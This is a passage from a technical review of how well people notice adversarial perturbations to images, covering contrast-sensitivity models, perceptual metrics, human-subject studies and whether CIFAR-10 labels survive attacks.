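*castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) is the most complete model of contrast sensitivity. It uses a single set of parameters fitted to data from 18 studies, and covers fineness, colour, brightness, flicker, the area of the pattern and its distance from the point where the viewer is looking. Larger patterns are easier to see up to a critical area, which is smaller for fine patterns. The model's error is 3.59 decibels, so its predicted thresholds are typically off by a factor of about 1.5. This error is not much larger than the variation between people, which was 2.5 to 3.7 decibels in five of the six grey-pattern data sets for which the paper reports it.

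These measurements use simple patterns on plain backgrounds. Winkler and Süsstrunk measured thresholds in photographs in *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*. In a dark room, 13 observers compared two copies of a greyscale image and chose the one that contained noise. The threshold was always lowest on a plain grey image. Noise at 5 to 10 cycles per degree was easier to see than noise of mixed frequencies, and noise at 10 to 20 cycles per degree was harder to see.

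Texture also hid some kinds of noise better than others. Doubling the contrast in the smoothest part of the image raised the threshold by about 67% for mixed noise, but by only 38% for the finest noise. A JND map cannot reproduce this difference, because it applies the same texture term to every perturbation.

### How small changes add up

The observers in that study said that they looked for the spots where the noise was easiest to see. A simple model of such a search starts with the chance of detecting the change at each pixel. Let δᵢ be the change at pixel i and Jᵢ its threshold, and suppose that the viewer detects that change alone with probability 1 − exp(−|δᵢ/Jᵢ|^β). This is the psychometric function used earlier for the hypothetical observer, with Jᵢ in place of α. If detection at each pixel is independent, the chance of missing every change is the product of the chances of missing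 each one. The chance of noticing something is then

P = 1 − exp(−D^β), where D = (Σ |δᵢ/Jᵢ|^β)^(1/β)

Combining local changes in this way is called pooling. When D is 1, the viewer notices the change 63% of the time. As β grows, D approaches the largest single ratio |δᵢ/Jᵢ|. Limiting D gives the L-infinity ball when β is infinite and J is the same for every pixel. Using a JND map to cap each pixel separately also treats β as infinite, so small changes never add up.

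Vision models often set β at about 4. Ten thousand pixels, each changed by a tenth of its threshold, then give D = (10,000 × 0.1⁴)^(1/4) = 1, so viewers would notice the change most of the time. One study of adversarial changes found that an exponent of 3 fits best, in which case a thousand such pixels are enough. A JND map used as separate caps would allow an attacker to change all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image by their full thresholds, which gives a D of about 15.

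In these figures, J is the threshold for a pixel that changes alone. But the thresholds in the luminance curve come from patches in which many pixels changed together, so they already include some pooling. If the lighter centre of the test patch covered 1,024 pixels, the threshold for one pixel alone would be 1,024^(1/4), or 5.7, times as high. With that correction, ten thousand pixels at a tenth of J give a D of 0.18. Changing all 50,176 pixels by their full J gives 2.6, so the map would still allow visible changes.

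Winkler and Süsstrunk's data suggest that β is more than 2. When they spread the noise over about four times the area, the total noise energy needed for detection rose. It would have stayed the same if β were 2, doubled if β were 4, and quadrupled if only the strongest spot counted.

Pooling changes pixel by pixel cannot account for how fine a pattern is, because the formula uses only the size of each pixel's change. Brightening every pixel by 8 levels gives the same D as raising and lowering alternate pixels by 8 levels in a checkerboard. A model has to separate coarse patterns from fine ones before pooling the changes.

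### Models calibrated for a screen and a viewer

*ColorVideoVDP* (Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that compares a changed image or video with its original and separates the patterns before pooling. The program first converts pixel values to light, using the screen's peak brightness and black level, and adds the room light that the screen reflects. In an office lit at 500 lux, for example, a screen that reflects 1% of the light falling on it adds 1.6 cd/m², or 2% of the brightness of white on the reference screen.

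The program then splits the image into light-dark, red-green and yellow-violet signals, and each signal into bands from coarse to fine. It works out the fineness in cycles per degree from the screen's size and resolution and the viewing distance. In each band it multiplies the contrast by the sensitivity that castleCSF predicts, so that a contrast of about 1 is just detectable on a plain background. The visible difference at each point is

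d = |T − R|^2.264 / (1 + M)

where T and R are the scaled contrasts of the changed and original images. M, the masking signal, depends on whichever of the two contrasts is smaller in the surrounding area. Noise added to a smooth sky therefore cannot hide itself, because the original has almost no contrast there.

Finally, the program pools the differences, with an exponent of 2 across pixels and 4 across bands and colours. It expresses the result in just-objectionable differences (JODs), where 10 means the images are identical. If one version scores 1 JOD lower than another, 75% of people should prefer the other in a direct comparison. Its developers trained the program on ratings of more than 4,000 images and on a new study in which 77 people compared distorted videos.

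A loss of 1 JOD is well above the threshold for noticing a change. With the published parameters, a pattern that covers a whole plain image at just-detectable contrast, and falls within one band, lowers the score by less than 0.03 JOD. Lowering it by a full JOD requires about six times that contrast. The program also averages over pixels, so obvious changes that cover only a small area have little effect on the score. In an image of a million pixels, changing a hundred pixels by ten times their threshold in the finest band lowers the score by only about 0.03 JOD. An attacker limited by this score could make a few pixels stand out clearly.

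*HDR-VDP-3* (Mantiuk, Hammou and Hanji, 2023) describes a program that can predict whether people will see a difference between two images. One mode estimates, for each part of the images, what share of people would notice a difference when the two are shown side by side. Another gives a single probability that a viewer detects any difference. Mantiuk and colleagues calibrated this second mode on simple patterns such as stripes and discs, and they warn that it may be less accurate for complex images. The program also models the scattering of light inside the eye and the effects of age. Unlike ColorVideoVDP, it has no model of colour vision, so it could miss a change like the grey patch turning pink.

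Hammou and colleagues tested 34 image and video measures, including both programs, against human thresholds. They gave each measure pairs of images, one with a pattern and one without, and varied the pattern's contrast. The alignment score is the correlation between the measure's output and the contrast divided by the human threshold, so 1 is a perfect score. The table includes two older measures for comparison. PSNR is based on the average squared difference between pixels, and SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

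| Measure | Pattern on plain grey | Pattern on stripes | Pattern in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| PSNR | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

HDR-VDP-3 is the only one of these five to score above 0.6 on all three tests. ColorVideoVDP's score on plain grey is partly circular, because castleCSF supplied both its sensitivity values and the human thresholds for that test. Mantiuk helped develop HDR-VDP-3, ColorVideoVDP and castleCSF, and co-wrote the comparison. None of the 34 measures is a pixel-based JND map, so the comparison does not show how well such maps fit.

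LPIPS reproduces masking well without having been trained on masking data. But *Active Image Indexing* found that, for small changes, LPIPS captured masking and brightness effects less well than handmade models. LPIPS's low score on plain grey may explain the difference, since faint changes in a smooth sky are similar to changes on plain grey.

The measures do worse with patterns far above threshold. People see strong stripes as about equally strong whether they are coarse or fine, and none of the 34 measures reproduced this. This would affect a budget set at many JNDs, but not a budget of one JND.

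The remaining error matters even close to the threshold. Suppose a tester uses castleCSF to set a limit at which viewers should detect the change 63% of the time. With β at 4, the pooling formula gives an actual detection rate of about 99% if the true threshold is 1.5 times lower than predicted, and about 18% if it is 1.5 times higher.

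## Experiments on whether people notice the changes

Researchers have calibrated models of human vision mainly on stripes, discs and plain patches, but attacks produce other patterns, so testing whether people notice those requires having someone look at attacked photographs. Luo, Boix and colleagues inspected a few hundred themselves for an early estimate in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015). An attack that changed every pixel by the same amount became slightly visible in almost all photographs at about 15 levels. For an attack concentrated on the object, the largest change to any pixel had to reach about 100 levels, although the average change per pixel was also about 15. Luo and colleagues called these figures rough and highly dependent on the image and the network, but they suggest that no single ε is the threshold of visibility for both attacks.

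Later researchers recruited outside observers and gave them defined tasks.

### Thresholds for ten kinds of change

Sen and colleagues enrolled 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants adjusted ten kinds of change on each of three photographs, which showed a panda, a macaw and a cat and were 299 × 299 pixels each. Eight of the changes raised dark pixel values and lowered bright ones, all by the same number of levels. These eight differed in how many values they affected (1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203), whether they changed only red or all three colours, and whether the pixels formed a rectangle, were scattered at random or covered the animal's eyes. The other two followed the patterns of standard attacks on Inception V3, an image classifier.

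Participants used the arrow keys to strengthen or weaken the change and submitted the picture once it looked just noticeably different. To catch inattentive people, Sen and colleagues added four trials in which the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. They excluded anyone who submitted outside steps 18 to 22 on even one of these trials, which left 42 people. The table gives some of the median thresholds.

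| Photograph | Pixel values changed | Where and which colours | Median threshold (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 30,603 | Large central square, all colours | 6 |
| Panda | 268,203 | Whole picture, all colours | 9.5 |
| Panda | 288 | Scattered dots, all colours | 31 |
| Panda | 288 | Scattered dots, red only | 57.5 |
| Cat | 30,603 | Large central square, all colours | 12 |
| Cat | 288 | Small central rectangle, all colours | 35 |
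| Cat | 288 | Eyes, red only | 37 |
| Cat | 288 | Scattered dots, red only | 62 |

When only one red value changed, many participants gave up without seeing anything, even at the maximum of 128 levels.

These medians contradict every pixel norm, not only L-infinity. A pixel norm with exponent p measures a change as

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

and approaches the L-infinity norm as p grows. If s values each change by a levels, the norm is a · s^(1/p). Suppose people notice a change once its norm passes some limit. Two changes to the same photograph with the same s should then become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. On the cat, the red dots and the red eyes both involved 288 values, yet the medians were 62 and 37. If people were equally sensitive to both, a gap this large would arise about once in 100,000 experiments. The two sets of scattered dots on the panda failed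 the same test, at 57.5 and 31.

The L-infinity norm equals *a*, so by that measure the cat's small rectangle and large square should have had the same threshold, but the median thresholds were 35 and 12.

Norms with a finite exponent also predict that changing more pixels lowers the threshold. The results mostly matched this, but on the panda the whole-picture change was harder to see than the large square. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border, which a whole-picture change doesn't have, stood out against the black-and-white fur.

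Participants noticed the attack patterns at smaller changes than the artificial ones. On the panda, the median threshold for an attack that moves all pixels equally was about 4 levels, compared with 9.5 for the whole-picture change. On the macaw, a stronger attack became noticeable at a root-mean-square change of about 2 levels, compared with 8.5 for the whole-picture change.

Three photographs are too few to establish a typical threshold, but one clear counterexample among them is enough to refute a rule that is supposed to hold for every photograph.

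### Other measures, and the exponent that fitted best

Sen and colleagues tried three alternatives to pixel norms: SSIM, earth mover's distance and the distance between activations in Inception V3's last hidden layer. Earth mover's distance treats pixel values as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one picture's piles into the other's. None of the three gave the same value for all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph.

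Network features failed most severely. On the macaw, the median distance at threshold was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for the stronger attack. But the attack targeted Inception V3, the network that supplied the features, so it was bound to move them a long way. The result is evidence against measuring visibility with the network under attack, but weaker evidence against using distances computed from a different network.

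Sen and colleagues looked for the best approximation by calculating how much each measure varied across participants and kinds of change, relative to the size of the original image. The 3-norm varied least. Across the four panda medians in the table and the 4-level attack, the largest L-infinity norm is about 14 times the smallest, while the largest 3-norm is about 3.3 times the smallest.

This exponent does the same job as β in the pooling formula, which vision scientists often set at about 4. The cat's two rectangular regions point to a similar value. Going from 288 to 30,603 values lowered the threshold from 35 to 12 levels, so

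(30,603 / 288)^(1/p) = 35 / 12

which gives p = 4.4. On the panda, by contrast, no positive exponent can explain why the threshold rose from the large square to the whole picture. The data therefore favour adding up small changes over counting only the largest one. They also show that adding up raw pixel changes is not enough, because colour, position and pattern affect visibility too.

### Same or different after a one-second look

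Changes are much easier to notice when participants can switch back to the original image in the same place on the screen. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, made the task much harder. They showed Mechanical Turk workers a photograph and its attacked copy in random order, for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. The blank removes the flicker that would otherwise reveal a change. The workers then said whether the two images were the same or different.

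The photographs came from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Laidlaw and colleagues report about 1,000 judgements for each combination of attack and size, but their total of 14,000 judgements over 21 combinations averages about 670 each. For L-infinity attacks, workers answered "different" for 7% of pairs at ε = 2, 11% at ε = 4 and 39% at ε = 8. They also answered "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs.

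Those percentages mix sensitivity with readiness to say "different". Signal detection theory measures sensitivity alone as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of changed pairs that people call different, and F is the share of identical pairs that they call different. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. At ε = 8, z(0.39) is −0.28 and z(0.041) is −1.74, so d′ is −0.28 − (−1.74), or about 1.5. It is about 0.3 at ε = 2 and about 0.5 at ε = 4.

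A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell changed pairs from identical ones. In a forced choice between a changed picture and its original, an observer with these sensitivities would be right about 57% of the time at ε = 2, 64% at ε = 4 and 85% at ε = 8, and would reach the usual threshold of 75% at about 6 levels. These workers were cautious about saying "different", and a more willing group with the same eyesight would have said it more often, so the 39% doesn't mean that most changes at 8 levels were invisible.

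The calculation assumes a simple yes-no model in which the observer forms one impression of how different the pictures are on each trial and answers "different" if it exceeds a fixed cut-off. Random variation in that impression follows a bell curve with the same spread for changed and identical pairs. People may instead form a noisy impression of each picture, subtract one from the other and answer "different" if the gap is large in either direction. In that case, the same answers imply values of about 0.75, 1.1 and 2.5, and people would be right about 79% of the time in a forced choice at ε = 4, above the usual threshold.

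Averaging across photographs also hides any differences in visibility between them. After the simple correction for false alarms, the 11% at ε = 4 becomes 7%. This could equally mean that every change was faintly visible or that the change was obvious in one photograph in fourteen and invisible in the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues made their attacks against classifiers trained to resist them, which probably affected the patterns people saw. According to *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019), visible artefacts appear when an attack has to fool robust networks reliably and efficiently. Robustness benchmarks test such networks, so the percentages are more relevant to those benchmarks than results for attacks on ordinary networks would be.

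In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared pairs of portraits side by side, so they didn't have to remember the first picture. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs at each of ε = 4, 8 and 16, and said either which picture was altered or that both were the same. The paper reports chance-level performance at ε = 4. But volunteers with only a faint suspicion could answer "the same" instead of guessing, so requiring them to pick one picture might have revealed some sensitivity.

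### Judging a picture without its original

A person screening uploads usually has no original to compare with. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with attacks designed to mislead AI models that interpret pictures. Participants saw 50 pictures in random order, 25 of them attacked, and had to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". On average across ten groups, they flagged 27.4% of the attacked pictures at ε = 8 and 42% at ε = 16.

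Participants also flagged 6.9% of the clean pictures in the ε = 8 test, but only 2% in the ε = 16 test. When ε doubled, the share of attacked pictures flagged rose by about half, while d′, which accounts for these false alarms, roughly doubled.

| Study | Original shown? | ε | Attacked pictures noticed | False alarms | d′ (yes-no model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Yes | 2 | 7% | 4.1% | 0.3 |
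| Laidlaw and colleagues | Yes | 4 | 11% | 4.1% | 0.5 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Yes | 8 | 39% | 4.1% | 1.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | No | 16 | 42% | 2% | 1.9 |

At ε = 8, people were less sensitive to the changes when they weren't shown the original. The two studies also used different attacks, pictures and observers, so the missing original may not explain the whole difference. Zhao and colleagues told people to look for perturbations, so an inspector who hasn't been warned might notice fewer.

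In a second test, ten people each saw 40 perturbed pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all at ε = 16. Zhao and colleagues falsely told them that exactly half the pictures were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious. People picked 84% of the pictures from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% of those from SSA-CWA, 32% from M-Attack-V2 and 30% from M-Attack. This shows that attacks with the same ε can differ greatly in visibility, but not how often people would notice each attack on its own, because the rates had to average 50%.

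In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) also measured how often people notice that an image has been perturbed. People almost always missed the smallest changes, but detected those at 4 and 8 levels with some consistency. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that robustness at low ε deserves more weight, and test their own models at 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels.

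In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, the change at ε = 8 was visible on close inspection in a minority of images. *RAID* (2025), a data set for testing detectors of AI-generated images, does not describe its perturbations at 8, 16 and 32 levels as imperceptible. It notes that a low score on a learned distance such as LPIPS means less measured distortion but does not show that the change is below the threshold of visibility.

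### What it takes to show that a change goes unnoticed

Finding no significant difference between attacked and original pictures does not show that they look alike, because the study may have had too few observers to detect a difference. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an equivalence test. The researcher first decides how large a difference would still count as negligible, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger.

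Participants in SCOOTER see one picture at a time, without the original, and rate it from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each person rates 50 real pictures, 50 attacked ones and six attention checks. An attack passes only if the average ratings of real and attacked pictures differ by no more than 0.2 points, after a statistical model has allowed for differences between people and between pictures. Fazlija and colleagues based that margin on the variation in ratings of real pictures.

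Before the main task, participants must pass a colour-vision test and identify the modified picture in at least five of six practice pairs. This screening removes many people. Fazlija and colleagues kept 74 of the 128 people they invited to the first experiment. Seventeen failed the colour test, although all had reported normal colour vision. They suspect that some of the seventeen failed through inattention. They put the cost of one study at about £215.

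A study with 346 participants tested six attacks that recolour pictures or alter them with an image generator. None met the study's standard for going unnoticed. AdvPP came closest, with average scores of −0.52 for attacked pictures and 0.59 for real ones, a gap more than five times the permitted margin. None of the six was an L-infinity attack, so the results provide no evidence about a safe value of ε. The same procedure could test L-infinity attacks at 2, 4 and 8 levels.

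The ratings also suggest that people judge real pictures differently depending on which altered pictures they see alongside them. Real pictures averaged 1.03 when mixed with the most garish recolouring, but only 0.59 when mixed with AdvPP's subtler changes. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar shift, with more false alarms at ε = 8 than at ε = 16. When changes are hard to see, people become more suspicious of untouched pictures, so a noticing rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate from the same condition.

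Fazlija and colleagues also compared the ratings with 15 automatic measures that compute how much a changed picture differs from its original. The best of them rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with the ratings of individual pictures. This counts against replacing observers with a formula, but the result comes from attacks that recolour or redraw parts of a scene. Raters may have judged whether the scene looked natural, which is different from noticing faint noise.

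### Unknown screens and distances

Online participants use their own screens and sit at distances the researcher doesn't know. Sen and colleagues allowed desktops, laptops and tablets. SCOOTER allows only desktops, but screen resolution still varies. One worker could plainly see a fine pattern, such as the one-pixel stripes described earlier, while another who sat farther away or used a sharper screen saw nothing. A browser that enlarges or shrinks the picture also changes the pattern.

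This problem mostly doesn't affect the main result of Sen and colleagues. Each participant adjusted all the kinds of change, presumably on the same screen, so differences between screens are unlikely to explain why red dots needed 62 levels and red eyes only 37. The thresholds themselves are less reliable. A figure such as 6 levels combines results from people with different eyesight, screens and rooms, and a careful inspector with a good monitor might notice a much smaller change.

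Participants' attention is just as hard to control. Laidlaw and colleagues included pairs of identical images to catch workers who answer "different" at random. But a worker who always answers "same" passes this check and lowers the measured rate of noticing for every attack. The sudden noise that Sen and colleagues used catches careless participants more effectively, and they excluded 26 of the 68 on that basis.

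The medium can matter too. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election-security experts reviewed physical examples instead of files on a screen. By majority vote, they judged L-infinity changes of 16 levels imperceptible, and changes of 64 levels imperceptible when the attack also limited how many pixels could change. Zhao and colleagues' observers, by contrast, flagged 42% of pictures at ε = 16. The pictures and attacks also differed, so the medium is only one possible reason for the different results.

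The missing information is a more serious problem for perceptual models such as ColorVideoVDP, which need it as input. If a prediction is wrong, we can't tell whether the error comes from the model or from a wrong guess about the screen. These experiments are therefore enough to reject a fixed norm but not to calibrate its replacement. Calibration would require forced-choice experiments with attacked photographs shown on a measured screen at a fixed distance.

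### Whether a small enough ball avoids the problem

There is still a case for using the L-infinity ball even if its shape is wrong. If ε is so small that people miss every change inside the ball, any failure an attack finds there is a failure on an unnoticed change. The full set of unnoticed changes contains the ball, so robust accuracy against the full set cannot be higher. A poor score inside the ball would therefore count against the model, even though the ball leaves out many unnoticed changes.

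Results from Laidlaw and colleagues allow a rough check. Their classifier, trained against L-infinity attacks, misclassified 18.3% of pictures without an attack. Under attack, the error rate rose to 30.4% at ε = 2, 44.3% at ε = 4 and 55.7% at ε = 8, so the attacks added about 12, 26 and 37 percentage points of error.

After the simple correction for false alarms, people noticed about 3% of the changes at ε = 2, 7% at ε = 4 and 36% at ε = 8. Even if every noticed change caused a new error, which is the worst case for this defence, unnoticed changes would still account for at least 9 percentage points of new error at ε = 2 and 19 at ε = 4. At ε = 8, this minimum falls to about 1 point. The true figure could be much larger, but these data aren't enough to establish it.

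The defence is thus reasonable at 2 levels, and at 4 levels for viewers who look only briefly. It is weaker for viewers who have time and can see the original, since half the participants in the study by Sen and colleagues noticed one attack on the panda at about 4 levels. At 8 levels, the claim that people miss nearly all changes in the ball is false.

Even a ball of 4 levels contains some visible changes. By the Weber calculation, one JND on a plain patch viewed in an office is between about 1.3 and 2.4 levels, so a square of clear sky that is 4 levels brighter than its surroundings should be visible. An attack aimed at the classifier is unlikely to produce such a square, though. The defence requires only that people miss the changes that cause failures, and a tester can check this by showing those changes to observers.

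Tests inside a small ball can reveal that a model is vulnerable to unnoticed changes, but a good score there doesn't show that the model is safe from them. Scattered red dots on the panda stayed below the median threshold up to 57 levels, far outside any ball in common use. A classifier could resist every change of up to 4 levels and still fail on dots like these.

This argument gives the least support to CIFAR-10 tests, which usually use an ε of 8 on pictures only 32 pixels wide. Sen and colleagues used pictures 299 pixels wide, and Laidlaw and colleagues used ImageNet photographs. Enlarging a thumbnail on a screen can turn each pixel into a visible block, which makes the pattern of changes look much coarser. Thresholds measured on larger photographs may therefore be too high for CIFAR-10 pictures.

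## Experiments on whether people still name the same object

Researchers test whether a visible change preserves the true label by showing people altered pictures and asking what is in them. In large photographs, people still name objects correctly when the changes are well above the level they start to notice. In thumbnails, they fail to name some objects correctly even when the change is 8 levels.

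### Equal distances, unequal effects

In three online studies, Sharif and colleagues had separate groups of people name original pictures and altered versions of them. They reasoned that an original and its altered version are definitely not alike if the groups disagree about what the picture shows, and probably alike if the groups agree. The study of L-infinity limits used 100 thumbnails from CIFAR-10 and 99 people. Each person saw 25 pictures, in three sizes, and chose one of ten labels for each, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

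One group saw the originals. The other two saw pictures made by attacking a robust network, each differing from its original by 0.1 of the full scale, or about 25 levels. After each step of the attack, Sharif and colleagues adjusted the picture to raise its similarity to the original, measured by SSIM, for one group and lower it for the other.

Of the other two studies, one used the L2 norm, the pixel norm with exponent 2, and the other used L0, the number of pixels changed. For the L0 study, a member of the team edited handwritten digits so that both people and the network would misclassify them. The table shows how often people gave the correct label.

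| Norm and pictures | Size of change | Originals | Altered to fool the network only | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 25 levels | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 (about 28 levels root-mean-square) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L0, handwritten digits | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |

In the L-infinity study, both sets of altered pictures were equally far from the originals, but people named 79% of one set correctly and only 36% of the other. Whether people still name the same object therefore depends at least as much on the pattern of the change as on its size, ε.

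These results don't show that today's limits are too loose, because 25 levels is more than three times the usual limit of 8. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that people might still name the same object under a lower limit. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, and people misnamed 9% of them before any attack.

Replacing the norm with SSIM would not solve the problem. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of itself. An SSIM limit loose enough to allow the harmless noise would also let an attacker replace one animal with the other.

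### Labels lost at 8 levels

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether larger networks and more training data could close the gap between classifiers' accuracy on altered and unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. At the standard limit of 8 levels, the best robust accuracy was then about 71%, while classifiers got nearly 100% of unaltered pictures right.

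They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic pictures, attacking the pictures during training so that the networks learned to resist (adversarial training). They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's error from its size and the amount of training data. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, one version is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

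L is the loss, a measure of error on attacked and unaltered test pictures combined. N is the number of adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of training pictures. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but the 0.48 remains. A second fitted formula converts the loss into accuracy under attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

A loss of 0.48 gives 89.8%, so the forecast is that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however large the network.

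The formula works well near the range of the data. With its extra terms for imperfect training images, it gives about 74% for the largest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, which scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. The plateau is much less certain. Another version of the scaling law levels off at a loss of 0.52, which corresponds to 87%. Nobody is likely to check either plateau estimate directly, because Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end processors.

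They then looked for why accuracy might stop short of 100%. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an AI model that can interpret pictures, tried to name the object in each of these 2,629 attacked pictures and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people were right about 64% of the time on average. If they had also named the objects in the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the forecast plateau.

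Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Some attacks added features of birds, deer or dogs that the originals lacked. The rest of the invalid pictures no longer showed any clear object.

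The match between the two figures near 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. The human figure comes from three people who worked on the project, and nobody tested the assumption that they would name the other 7,371 pictures correctly. The same people also misnamed some of the originals, so some of the 727 pictures may have been hard to name even before the attack. Their accuracy on the attacked pictures was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, which implies that a third or more of their errors would have occurred without an attack.

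Even allowing for this, the study contradicts the view in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* that attacks at 8 levels leave CIFAR-10 labels unchanged. The difference may be due to how robust the networks were. The best one in that paper had a robust accuracy of 58%, compared with 74% for the network that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked. An attack on an ordinary classifier can exploit patterns that mean nothing to people. A robust classifier is unaffected by many of those patterns, so the attack has to alter features people rely on too. The paper itself derives this result for a simplified two-class task.

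If that explanation is right, the same ball becomes a less fair test as models improve. More of the attacks that still succeed will work by changing what the picture shows, and the benchmark will count the model's answer as an error even when most people would agree with it.

### How much of the gap lost labels explain

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has barely risen since 2024. The ranked models that Bunzel analysed in July 2026 all date from 2018 to 2024, and the best score is still 75.28%. The top model is probably Bartoldson and colleagues' network with a modification that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced the modification, reports almost the same accuracy on unaltered pictures for that combination as the top model achieves. Its figure of 78.21% under attack is not comparable with the 75.28%, because it comes from a single attack instead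 of AutoAttack's four. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network in first place.

The 727 invalid pictures, whose original labels no longer apply, account for only 28% of that network's errors under attack. Removing them from the test raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The network still fails on 1,902 pictures that count as valid, so most of its errors are real failures rather than a result of the attack budget.

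### Faint objects lose their labels first

How much change alters a label varies by picture, and *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* proposes contrast as an important reason. Its researchers compared attacked pictures from CIFAR-10 and from a set of house numbers. Low-contrast pictures lost their labels at smaller values of ε than high-contrast pictures, which kept theirs even under large changes. The researchers supported this hypothesis by looking at examples themselves, without a study of outside observers.

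An L-infinity ball of radius ε lets an attacker erase any edge of up to 2ε levels. Suppose a picture shows a bird at level 122 against a sky at 132. With ε = 5, an attacker can move both to 127, and the bird disappears. With ε = 8, the attacker can make the bird 6 levels lighter than the sky. But if the bird is at 72 and the sky at 182, an attacker with ε = 8 can only reduce the contrast from 110 levels to 94.

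A contrast-based limit would lower the budget for the faint bird and raise it for the other. If the limit were a quarter of the difference between object and background, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 2.5 levels in the first picture and 27.5 in the second. Both birds would keep at least half their contrast.

A JND map changes the limit in the same direction, though less steeply. If we take the difference across the bird's outline as the local contrast, the map described earlier allows changes of about 3.8 levels at the edge of the faint bird and 14.8 at the edge of the other. The faint bird then keeps at least 2.4 of its 10 levels of contrast, whereas the standard ball would let an attacker remove the bird. So a map may protect labels better than a single ε does, even if its thresholds are too high or too low to predict whether people notice a change.

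The benefit depends on where the contrast is measured. A limit based on the average contrast of a whole picture would be far too high for a faint bird above a boldly patterned hillside. A map of local contrast avoids that mistake, but it gives an edge that distinguishes a deer from a horse the same limit as any other edge of the same strength.

### Changes that sway people's choices

People can name an object correctly and still be influenced by an attack. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by bursts of high-contrast noise. People then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The attack changed pixels by up to 32 levels to make ten classifiers choose the wrong label. Elsayed and colleagues chose that limit so that people could notice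 the change but would still name the object correctly if they had enough time.

People made more mistakes on the attacked photographs than on the originals. To check that noise alone was not the cause, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the amount of noise the same but broke its alignment with the picture, and people made fewer mistakes than with the unflipped perturbation. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might have to label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog when the photograph carried a perturbation of up to 40 levels towards "dog". They picked the label the attack targeted more than half the time.

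Some of the attacks altered dark regions, and Elsayed and colleagues point out that a small ε can look larger there. Weber's law predicts the same for a screen in a dim room, the setup they used in the experiment.

A later study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), used smaller changes and no time limit. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph. For example, one copy of a photograph of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to say which copy looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Someone unaffected by the perturbations would pick each copy half the time.

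At an ε of only 2 levels, people made the choice that the attack favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that had not been used to create the attack. The effect on people was tiny, but it was statistically reliable with 389 participants, and it grew with ε. Participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, according to Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*. When people had to name a single altered picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

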